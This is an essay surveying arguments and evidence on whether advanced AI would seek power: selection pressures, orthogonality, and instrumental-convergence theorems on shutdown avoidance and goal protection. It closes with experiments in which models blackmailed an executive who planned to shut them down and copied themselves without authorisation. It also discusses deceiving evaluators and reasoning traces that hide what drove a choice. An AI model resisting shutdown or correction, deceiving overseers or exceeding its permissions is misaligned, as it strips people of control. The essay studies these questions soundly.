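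A popular version of the argument, Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, illustrates complete domestication with a cow from a Douglas Adams novel that wants to be eaten and recommends its best cuts to diners. An AI should be just as willing to let people switch it off or reprogram it. Real cattle still kick and struggle at slaughter after thousands of years of breeding because they inherited an instinct for self-preservation from wild ancestors. AI systems have no such ancestors, so their breeders would only have to avoid creating that instinct rather than remove it.

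### Breeders get what they reward

Dog breeders can recognise a dog that bites, but it is much less certain that the people selecting AI systems can recognise the trait they need to remove. A breeder who misjudges a trait may spread it. Flattery is an example, because users reward it even though it can harm them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and sycophantic, the opposite of domineering. It also warns that flattering chatbots may push people with unrealistic beliefs deeper into those beliefs, but does not treat this as a problem for the domestication view.

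*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that produced an unwanted trait. Twenty agents running the same language model answered an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, the researchers charged agents one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded copy of a more profitable agent's prompt.

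Over ten runs of this market, average output fell from 309 tokens to 160. Accuracy fell from 37 percent to 10, although it did not affect payments. The model needs tokens to work through a hard calculation, so selecting agents that used fewer tokens also selected less accurate ones. In a second market, which fined wrong answers and charged nothing for tokens, accuracy rose to 94 percent. In a control version that replaced agents at random, accuracy went from 38 to 67 percent, a change that could have been chance. Rewording the prompts therefore does not explain the collapse. Scheming does not explain it either, because the agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the payment rules.

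The experiment shows that selecting for one trait can change another unintentionally, but it does not show selfishness emerging. The trait that got worse was competence. Real customers would soon notice the wrong answers, and few would keep paying full price for them. A harmful trait would be more likely to last if customers could not easily see it and it came with something they wanted.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a population of programs that design their own successors, while humans decide how much computing power each program's successors receive. That allocation is the program's fitness. Fitness does not have to rise, since a line of programs could design worse and worse successors. Harris therefore assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed minimum chance of starting a line of successors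 like itself. Under these assumptions, the population ends up concentrated at the highest fitness it can reach.

Suppose fitness has two parts, *f* = *u* + *d*, where *u* is how useful a program actually is and *d* is the extra credit it gets by fooling its evaluators. A program with *u* = 9 and *d* = 0 loses to one with *u* = 9 and *d* = 3, and also to a less useful one with *u* = 7 and *d* = 4. Selection therefore favours deception as well as usefulness, even though the humans who allocate the computing power want only usefulness. Harris suggests allocating it by performance on tasks with objectively checkable results, which would help wherever such tasks exist. It is hard to see what that task would be for a system that advises a government.

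Boudry and Friederich anticipate a version of this objection. They say an AI that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. Harris's model avoids this circularity because its programs don't need a motive to deceive. A program that happens to give answers its evaluators overrate gets more computing power, and so do its successors. But the model does not show that machines would come to rule. A program can be good at producing answers that get overrated without wanting to govern anyone, and Harris leaves out programs that communicate with one another or adapt to what the humans do.

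### When people no longer control the copying

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one case. If AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing for computing power without human supervision, selection would probably make them selfish and hard to switch off. In *Evolvable AI*, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels make nearly the same distinction, between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They expect ecosystem scenarios much sooner than Boudry does.

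They also think the comparison with farm animals is too comforting. Farmers select for traits such as milk or coat colour, which don't affect their ability to control the herd. AI developers select for intelligence, and human superiority in intelligence is what makes control possible. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess programs now far outstrip every grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. This is a good reply to the claim that ability creates ambition, but a weaker reply to the objection about control, because a chess program can only choose chess moves. A system that can write software and persuade people would be harder to restrain if its goals went wrong, for whatever reason.

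Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders can judge a complex AI only by how it behaves in tests, which will often miss rare, catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited security holes to do so without authorisation. A single successful copy is a necessary first step towards evolution, but evolution would need many generations of varied copies outside human control. Boudry also expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, but he thinks docile AIs would hunt them down. He compares feral AIs to computer viruses, which defenders have contained for decades without a catastrophe. His forecast therefore relies on the docile AIs staying docile as they become capable enough to stop the feral ones.

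Samuel Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would depend on people. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, modeled this idea mathematically and found that dependence alone is not enough. In their model, an AI system can put some of its effort into helping people or put all of it into copying itself, so a system that helps people makes fewer copies. If everyone benefits from the help, including rival AI systems that rely on a prosperous humanity, the share of systems that help will shrink.

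Helping people can benefit a lineage of machine copies. Related copies share the same software and data centres, so one fault can take down all of them, and people may choose to restore the ones that have been useful. In an invented example, a copy that helps people leaves two successors in a normal generation, and a copy that serves only itself leaves three. A shared fault strikes in one generation out of ten, and people then restore all the helpful copies and none of the others. A lineage that never helps dies out at the first fault, while one that always helps grows 512-fold over ten generations. Growth is highest, at about 2,300-fold, when each copy has a 30 percent chance of helping.

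The advantage is fragile. If people restored both kinds of copy equally, a lineage that never helped would grow fastest. If a quarter of the selfish copies could recover from a fault without human aid, helping would no longer be an advantage. Lo and Zhao prove general versions of both points. Selection favours not helping when people are too poor at telling the two kinds apart, or when AI systems can restore themselves too well. People also have a reason to neglect telling them apart, because everybody gains if AI systems stay helpful but the burden of checking falls on whoever does it, so each person would rather leave it to someone else.

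Boudry and Friederich are right that competition does not automatically produce machines with a lust for power, and Hendrycks's argument requires more than Lewontin's three conditions. But their comparison with dogs assumes that breeders can see what they are selecting and keep control of the copying. The further either assumption is from true, the more plausible it is that selection would produce selfish motives. Even then, selection would favour whatever helps copies spread, and ruling humans is only one thing that might help.

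### Would a superintelligence discover what is right?

The hopeful view is that intelligence brings a wish to do good. Hendrycks, who rejects this view, summarises the version associated with the philosopher Peter Singer. People once cared only about their family and tribe, and later extended their concern to other nations, races and sexes. If reasoning drove this expansion, better reasoners should extend it further, and a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people in ethics as in physics. It would then know not to harm people by the time it was able to.

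The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the opposing view the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper, "The Superintelligent Will". The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. The name refers to a graph with intelligence and final goals on axes at right angles, where a mind could lie almost anywhere. Bostrom's examples include a superintelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever. He says "more or less" to allow for exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a simple mind to hold.

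The thesis fits with David Hume's account of motivation. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. People use reason to work out what the world is like and what would follow from their actions, but they also need a desire that makes one result worth pursuing. If two engineers discover the same crack in a bridge, one might warn the drivers while the other bets against the builder's shares. Studying the crack further would help each engineer carry out their plan, but it would not make their goals more alike.

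Pinker, Zador and LeCun also separate intelligence from goals, saying that intelligence helps a machine achieve its goals but does not determine what they are. If intelligence does not make a machine want to rule people, they cannot rely on it to make the machine care about people either.

Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, have often resisted the thesis. Their objection also requires that a rational agent who recognises a moral truth will be moved by it. Otherwise, a machine could know every moral truth and ignore them all, much as a doctor can know what smoking does and still smoke. This further claim has some plausibility. If a man agreed that torturing people for fun was wrong but felt no reluctance to do it, one might well doubt that he had understood the word "wrong".

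Bostrom replies that the thesis concerns intelligence, which may be narrower than rationality in the fullest sense. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational, but the man could still be an excellent engineer or general. A machine unmoved by moral truth might be defective in the same way without being any worse at planning. The realist could therefore be right about reason and the machine still be dangerous.

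The philosophers Vincent Müller (not the evolutionary biologist) and Michael Cannon raised a different objection in their 2022 paper "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" They argue that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that machines will surpass humans refers to human-style general intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. The claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence refers only to skill at reaching goals. A person who had spent ten years counting sand would probably begin to wonder why. A machine would need the same ability to match human general intelligence, and it might then stop counting.

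One answer is that the danger never depended on general intelligence in this full sense. Skill in engineering, strategy and persuasion could give a machine the final say even if it never reflected on its goals. Another is that reflecting on a goal requires a standard to judge it by. A machine whose only goal is to count sand will judge that goal by how much sand would get counted, and approve. People revise their goals partly because they have many that conflict. For example, someone who loves both their career and their family may give up the career for the family.

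This second answer works best for a machine with one clearly defined goal, but training may well produce machines with a disorderly mix of goals. Such a machine might change its goals considerably on reflection, and the result would depend on which goals it started with. Müller and Cannon therefore give a reason to expect less stable goals, but not much reason to expect kinder ones.

### Good machines and human welfare

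Hendrycks points out that even if a superintelligence does find the moral truth, as the hopeful view holds, people would be safe only if that truth were good for humans when machines applied it, and if the machines acted on it. The second condition is again the question of motivation, while the first receives less attention than it deserves.

Utilitarians hold that agents should maximise total happiness. A utilitarian machine might want people to be happy but conclude that it had a duty to replace them, because the energy that supports one human could support many happy digital minds. A machine that followed Kant would refuse to kill or deceive any rational being, but might do little to help people flourish in a world that machines designed for machines. John Rawls asked people to choose a society's rules without knowing their own position in it, which should lead them to protect the weakest.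 But Hendrycks observes that people who try this exercise rarely consider that they might be a cow. Machines could leave humans out for similar reasons.

The way humans treat cattle is a serious problem for the hopeful view that intelligence brings a wish to do good. Many thoughtful people believe that humans matter more than cattle because humans think and feel in richer ways. If they are right, and superintelligent machines have far richer minds than humans, then humans matter less than those machines. A machine could then treat people as decent farmers treat their animals without making any moral mistake. Someone who finds this conclusion unacceptable can reject the principle, but should then ask why they used it to rank humans above cattle.

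A machine could also rule humans without ranking them low. Parents stop a toddler from running into the road because they care about the child and know more about cars. A benevolent superintelligence would know more than any adult about diet, marriage and war, and might overrule people on all three. It would hold back if the moral truth gave great weight to people running their own lives. That may be the case, but the machine's intelligence could not make it so.

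People would also have trouble checking a machine's moral conclusions. A real moral discovery might seem monstrous to them, as the abolition of slavery did to many slave owners, and a machine with bad values and a talent for argument could make the same recommendation in the same words.

### From possible goals to likely ones

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible. If it is correct, intelligence alone does not rule out a hostile or indifferent superintelligence, but the thesis does not establish how probable one is. A dog could in principle have almost any temperament, but a puppy from a careful Labrador breeder will very likely be friendly.

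Developers don't pick an AI system's goals at random from a list of all conceivable ones. They train the system on human writing and reward it for being helpful, and both shape the result. So even though human welfare plays no part in most conceivable goals, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence will probably ignore human welfare. The thesis supports that conclusion no more than it supports the hope that wisdom will bring kindness.

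Training does not guarantee the intended goal either, because developers reward a system's behavior, and different goals can produce the same behavior. A machine whose goal is to help people will behave like one whose goal is to win their approval until the work becomes too difficult for people to tell good help from bad. How often training produces the approval-seeking goal, or a worse one, depends on the methods developers use and on how well they can examine what a system has learned.

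## Would machines seek power as a means to other goals?

A machine could seek power without any wish to dominate, because power is useful for achieving other goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites Marvin Minsky's example of a machine tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. The machine might rationally turn the planet, people included, into computers, because more computers would make a proof more likely.

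Instrumental convergence is the general claim that agents with very different final goals tend to share instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. If it is true, it supports the motive premise without assuming that machines have primate ambition, an assumption that Pinker, Zador and LeCun rightly refuse to make.

### The argument in four premises

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all goal-seeking systems will try to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, protect their goals from modification and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, and expected them in any system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

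Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave a similar list, which includes better thinking and better technology, but objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return without any urge to do so, because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want. A machine could likewise avoid destruction because it would interfere with the machine's other goals, even if the machine placed no value on its own existence.

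The argument that such a machine would seek power has four premises:

1. Horizon: the machine has goals that extend some way into the future.
2. Usefulness: power helps with most such goals.
3. Cost: the machine can get power at a cost it finds acceptable.
4. Restraint: nothing else the machine wants forbids taking power.

Whether power is useful for achieving other goals depends on what counts as helping. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The usual account, which most of the formal work adopts, is that something promotes a goal if it makes success more probable.

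Whether a machine should expect to gain by trying to take control depends on what it would get by cooperating. Suppose it rates complete success at 100 and total failure at 0, and expects to reach 30 if it keeps working with people. If an attempt to take control would end in either complete success or total failure, it is worth making only when the chance of success exceeds 30 percent. If the machine expects to reach 95 by cooperating, the chance must exceed 95 percent. Two machines with the same goals could therefore behave differently if one is stronger and so more likely to succeed. Bostrom warns that a machine that wants to calculate digits of pi may work peacefully with people as long as that yields the most digits, and turn on them once it expects to get more without them.

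### Counting goals

Turner and colleagues gave the usefulness premise a mathematical form. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which is a set of states with moves between them. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and represents the agent's goal. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, fixes how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. The power of a state *s* is then

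POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent starting there can collect. The average is over many possible reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent cannot change where it already is, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. By this definition, a state gives an agent power to the extent that the agent could do well from there across many possible goals.

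Suppose a machine can shut down or stay on. Shutting down leads to a dead end, where it stays for good. Staying on leads to a junction, from which it can go to any one of three other end states and remain there. The machine cares only about where it ends up, and nobody knows its goal, so we draw the values of the four end states independently from one continuous distribution. Shutting down is better only if the dead end has the highest value, which happens in one case out of four because each end state is equally likely to have it. Staying on is better in the other three. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

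The theorem does not require random draws. Take any four different values, say 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states. Six put the 4 on the dead end, and the other 18 favour the junction. Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with this kind of symmetry, at least half of all such reassignments favour keeping options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised the figure to at least three-quarters for a small environment much like this one, and showed that more symmetries make the tendency stronger. If the junction led to 999 end states instead of three, shutting down would be best in one case out of 1,000.

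In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including those that have nothing to do with the game's score. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents pursuing such rewards would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that these agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

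### What the theorem assumes

The agents in the theorem choose perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe. Real systems choose imperfectly and observe only part of their world, although a later chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned behaviour. The agents in the shutdown result also care about the distant future. A machine with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead, so it would compare the dead end with the junction and ignore everything beyond. If the values of the dead end and the junction were drawn from the same distribution, each move would be better half the time.

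Seeking more power is not always worthwhile. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the route to more power is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals. Similarly, a central station offers a traveller more trains, but going there wastes time if the local station serves most of the likely destinations.

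The symmetry over goals matters most. Counting 18 assignments against six is informative about a real machine only if all 24 are about equally likely, and training is meant to make some more likely than others. Suppose the dead end is "finish the report and stop" and the developers reward exactly that. The junction is still the better choice under 18 of the assignments, but the developers have deliberately picked one of the other six. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. So the theorem gives reasonable odds for somebody who knows nothing about a machine's goals, but the people who trained it should know something about them.

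### More likely is not the same as likely

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a machine's goals are random, and finds that surprisingly little follows. He distinguishes between whether power is useful to have and whether it is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he won't try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money.

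Gallow then imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. This fits the worked example, where the dead end has an even chance of being preferred to any single end state and is at a disadvantage only against the best of three. In decisions with several stages, Gallow finds the same bias towards choices that leave more choices for later. He also finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance and, in many cases, towards keeping one's present desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement.

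Favoring options that leave more choices later can lead an agent to risk death, as Gallow shows with a game of Russian roulette. At each turn Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, which carries a one-in-six risk of death and otherwise leads to the same choice again. Most complete plans begin with pulling the trigger, so a Sia with random desires will probably pull it. Gallow also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will almost certainly say neither.

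The roulette result assumes that Sia can care about every detail of how events unfold as readily as about how they end. If Sia wanted a bridge built, pulling the trigger would not help and might destroy Sia before the bridge was built. Developers mostly train AI systems to produce results of this sort, so survival is a more common instrumental goal for those systems than for Sia. But this reply depends on knowing something about the machine's goals, and Gallow seems to be right in his main conclusion that nobody can assess the danger without such knowledge.

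*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow without counting goals. It argues that any goal that takes a month of continued operation is harder to achieve if the machine is shut down after a week. The exception is when somebody else would finish the work. Bostrom observes that software able to copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, and LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions a weaker AI that destroys itself to make way for a stronger one with the same goal. Even without the exception, the argument establishes only an incentive to avoid shutdown, as *The Veto Variable* concedes. It doesn't show how strong that incentive is compared with everything else the machine wants.

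### When power has no single measure

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends more of the original claim than Gallow does. Tarsney defines power as the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes, and compares several versions of the idea. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers everything the other does and something extra. If the position expands the agent's options in every direction, as a large sum of money roughly does, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it.

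Real choices are rarely so clear-cut. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of an agent about whose goals nothing is known. A version of his proof with four possible outcomes shows why. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other position lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving one sixth for each of the others. The table gives the chance of a good outcome when the agent uses its position well.

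| | Strike out one outcome | Raise one outcome to one half |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes three of the four outcomes | 100% | 83% |
| Agent that likes only one of the four | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to satisfy wants the power to avoid disasters, while a demanding one wants the power to achieve a rare success. A position that offers one of these powers is therefore not simply more powerful than a position that offers the other.

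The difficulty of ranking positions by power disappears for an agent that could bring about any outcome it liked, because no other position could serve its goals better. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict behaviour best for machines with a good chance of near-absolute power, and poorly for machines with many rivals and no hope of coming close to it. This is a serious qualification for AI systems that must compete with equals, but it offers little reassurance about a superintelligence far ahead of everyone else. The argument must also still assume that the gains from seeking power outweigh the drawbacks, because a machine that already gets 95% of what it wants has little to gain from absolute power. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the wider argument for catastrophe deserves, but he says a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be more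 than enough to worry about.

### From wanting power to taking it from everyone

People who seek power usually stop well short of seeking all of it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many agents will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third claim, which is much stronger than the other two, supports a prediction of catastrophe. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without obliterating every competitor, perhaps because they give at least some weight to the welfare of foreigners.

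Both examples involve agents with scruples. An indifferent machine, whose final goals give human welfare no weight, would not have that reason to stop. States also hold back because their rivals can hurt them, but a superintelligence with its own industry might have little to fear. The examples therefore show that the restraint premise can fail, and the dispute is over how often it would fail for machines.

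One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorem is that it concerns shutdown, which a machine can avoid without disempowering anybody. He is right that the theorem covers only shutdown. But a machine that could reliably stop people from switching it off would have the final say over whether it keeps running, and perhaps over most other matters if people had no other way to constrain it. People would then be subordinate to the machine without any catastrophe in Thorstad's sense.

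Another objection is that counting states also supports implausible conclusions. Thorstad adds a harmless region called Dreamland to the model. The machine can enter it but never leave, and once there it only does things like count sheep. If Dreamland adds 96 end states to the worked example, for a total of 100, the same reasoning makes entering Dreamland the best move in 96 cases out of 100. If that prediction is sound, anyone can make a machine safe by giving it enough harmless options like these. The prediction may instead fail because the machine would regard the Dreamland states as much the same, in which case the number of states on each side was never a good guide to its choices.

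This is a strong objection to treating a count of states as a forecast, but it weakens the informal argument much less, because that argument rests on what power can do. A machine that wants to cure a disease can't do so in Dreamland or while it is off, however many kinds of sheep Dreamland contains. The informal argument must still assume that the machine wants something in the outside world.

The remaining objection is about reassigning values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the crimes he could commit doesn't make him more likely to commit one either. He expects a superintelligence trained on reasonably good data to be similarly unlikely to end up with harmful values.

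The analogy is sound if the upbringing worked, but developers might reward the wrong thing. Thorstad discusses this worry separately, using Russell's example of a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everybody tumours to speed up the trials. He replies that language models understand morality well enough to be much less prone to such mistakes. When he gave GPT-4o the same aim and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question shows only that it knows what people consider wrong, not that it cares. Several groups have gathered better evidence by testing what models do when they have a goal and an opportunity.

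### Would a machine protect its goals?

Bostrom's list includes resistance to goal changes, which directly affects whether people could correct a mistake. If machines resist such changes, one that leaves training with a bad goal will try to keep it. The usual explanation is that a machine that wants paperclips would make fewer of them if it stopped wanting them, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

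Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. A woman who wants to run a marathon but refuses to train fails to take the means to her own end. If she loses interest in marathons, she no longer has that end, so she is not failing in this way. In their terms, abandoning a goal is not a failure of means-rationality, which concerns how an agent pursues the ends it has. Whether it should have those ends is a matter of ends-rationality, which the argument for instrumental convergence does not rely on.

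*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* makes a good point about agents that drift from one goal to another, but it applies less well to a machine that is choosing whether to accept a change. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader replied that people will probably build AI systems that judge all future states by their present values. If such a machine valued paperclips, it would compare how many would result from accepting the change with how many would result from refusing it, and refuse. Gallow's model supports a similar conclusion. If Sia, the agent in the model, keeps her desires, she can pick the better of two prizes, while changed desires would settle the prize for her. She therefore compares the better of two values with a single value, and if all three are drawn from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

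Building machines that judge the future by their present values is a design choice, though perhaps a natural one. If Southan and colleagues are right, a machine could be fully competent at reaching its goals and still let people replace those goals.

### Goals that would block the inference

A machine with a short horizon has little use for power that takes time to acquire. Gallow gives the example of a machine that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and gathering resources would delay it. Suppose a machine can finish a task worth 1 now, or spend ten steps gathering resources and then finish one worth 5. If its discount factor γ is 0.5 per step, the later reward is worth about 0.005 now, so the machine finishes the first task immediately. If γ is 0.99, the later reward is worth about 4.5, so the machine gathers resources first. Short horizons would make machines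 less useful commercially, because much of the work that people would most like to hand over takes months or years.

Giving a machine a bounded goal does not reliably limit the resources it uses. Bostrom considers a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Because it might have miscounted, it could use more resources to check its count, and then to check that check. It would continue indefinitely if there were no penalty for using resources. A small penalty solves this problem. If the chance of a miscount is one in a million, and the penalty for another check is more than a millionth of the value of success, the machine will stop. A goal of using as few resources as possible, which LessWrong Wiki lists among the exceptions, works similarly. Telling a machine to accept any plan with a 99 percent chance of success would not be enough, because a plan to seize a factory might also qualify.

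Giving a machine deference to people as a final goal would remove the restraint premise most directly. Deference as an instrumental goal would not be enough, because it lasts only while it serves the machine's other goals, as with Bostrom's pi calculator. A machine that valued deference for its own sake would accept shutdown even when shutdown ruined its other plans. Its tendency to protect its goals would then benefit people, because it would resist unauthorised attempts to make it less deferential.

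Such a goal would need careful wording. If a machine wants people to approve of what it does, it can get that approval by manipulating them. If it wants people to keep the final say for the next thousand years, it has a reason to seize control now, to protect them from rival machines or their own carelessness. To be safe, it would have to want to defer at each moment, rather than to maximise deference in the world. Tarsney allows for something like this when he mentions agents that are averse to power-seeking itself, whatever it might achieve. He notes that someone who knows nothing about an agent should think an attraction to power just as likely as an aversion to it. Developers can try to train the aversion, but they would have to make it strong enough to hold when power is easy to get and very useful.

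### What happens to the people

Even if all four premises hold for some machine and it secures the land, energy and computers it needs, it has not necessarily taken anything from anyone. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza, each so meek that they would go along with any topping another suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses by it. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power will also disempower others.

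People and an indifferent machine would probably want different things at some point, but the machine could respond in several ways. Bostrom notes that humans might threaten it and are certainly made of matter it could use, which would be reasons to remove them. If it could get all the energy it needed in space, fighting over the Earth might not be worth the trouble, and it could leave people to run their own affairs until it wanted something they had. It would have a reason to govern them only if it needed their labour, as Butler expected, or if supervising them was the easiest way to stop them interfering. The same final goal could lead to any of these outcomes, depending on what people could do to the machine and how hard it would be to stop them.

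## What today's AI systems show about machine motives

Whether a machine would seek power depends on its motives, and existing AI systems are the only machines whose motives anyone can test. The most capable ones are language models, programs that learn to continue text from a very large amount of human writing. That writing includes novels about robot uprisings and memoirs of ambitious politicians, so a model can produce a convincing speech about enslaving humanity without having that goal.

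### Telling a motive from a performance

A model with a simulated office job might delete a rival's files because it wants the rival to fail, because the scenario reads like a thriller and it is playing the villain, or because it mistook the files for duplicates. If the deletion was a mistake, the behavior should stop once someone corrects the model's false belief. If the model was playing a role, the behavior should fade when researchers describe the same choice in less dramatic terms. If the model has a motive, that motive should appear in many settings, persist when acting on it puts the model at a disadvantage, and guide what the model does when it believes the situation is real.

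Nobody can directly observe what a model takes to be real. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this chain of thought is useful but can leave out what drove the behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models often switched to an answer because of a planted hint, but mentioned the hint in their written reasoning only 20 to 30 percent of the time.

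A model that imitates a blackmailer can do as much harm as one with a motive, because it sends real threats if it is connected to a real email account. The difference helps predict when the threats will recur, since imitated threats should reappear in situations that suggest the same story, while a motive could affect the model's behavior in any situation.

### What models say they want

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported what happened when they further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. None of the examples concerned politics or AI, but the retrained model gave hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about a fifth of the time. Its answers included the claim that AIs should rule humans. The training had almost no such effect when the requests were for flawed code to use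 in a computer security class.

The code was equally flawed in both versions, so the hostility seems to have come from what the examples implied about their author. Someone who slips flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious, and human writing contains many malicious characters for a model to imitate. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that the narrow training erodes the internal structures that define the model's alignment. The two explanations are compatible, because a model might imitate a malicious character once the structures that suppressed that behavior are damaged.

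The experiment is weak evidence of a wish to rule, because most of the retrained model's answers were normal and it gave up nothing by talking about ruling humans. It is better evidence that developers can change a model's apparent values without intending to. It also shows how a machine with no primate ancestors could pick up hostile ambitions from human writing.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for stable preferences in 23 AI models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made the models choose between them two at a time. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they used a sample. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any habit of picking the first option.

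Preferences are coherent if they do not form a circle. A model that prefers a parrot to a bicycle and a bicycle to a guitar should also prefer the parrot to the guitar. In the largest models, fewer than one in a hundred sets of three choices formed a circle. When answering open-ended questions, the largest models chose their most valued option more than 60 percent of the time.

GPT-4o's choices implied some ugly preferences, such as valuing its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such ratios by fitting a curve, *U* = *a* ln *N* + *b*, to the value a model placed on *N* lives in each country. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e* raised to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*. A difference of 2.3*a* gives a ratio of ten and a difference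 of 4.6*a* gives a ratio of a hundred, so moderate differences in fitted value can produce shocking ratios. The same model may deny having any such preference when someone asks it directly.

The results on power were more reassuring. With some exceptions, larger models had a stronger preference against an AI gaining power by force than smaller ones did. The models' moderate preference for an AI gaining power without force did not change with size. Larger models were also less favourable to having their own values changed. This is consistent with Bostrom's argument about goal protection, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it does not show that models resist such changes.

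The models' preferences also became more alike as the models grew larger, probably because companies train on much the same text. If that continued in far stronger systems, people would be less able to rely on one company's machines to restrain another's.

*Utility Engineering* supports the idea that models have consistent preferences, but this doesn't show that they have motives, since a fictional character can have consistent preferences too. The models had to answer "A" or "B", they gave up nothing by choosing, and their choices had no consequences. The study also dates from early 2025, and the models it tested have since been replaced by newer ones.

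### Blackmail and fraud in simulated offices

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* gave 16 models from several companies simulated office jobs with access to email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, used the affair to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs. Models from every major developer tested did something harmful in at least some scenarios, either when threatened with replacement or when their assigned goal conflicted with their simulated employer's plans. Anthropic wrote that such conduct came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning", in a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case outside experiments.

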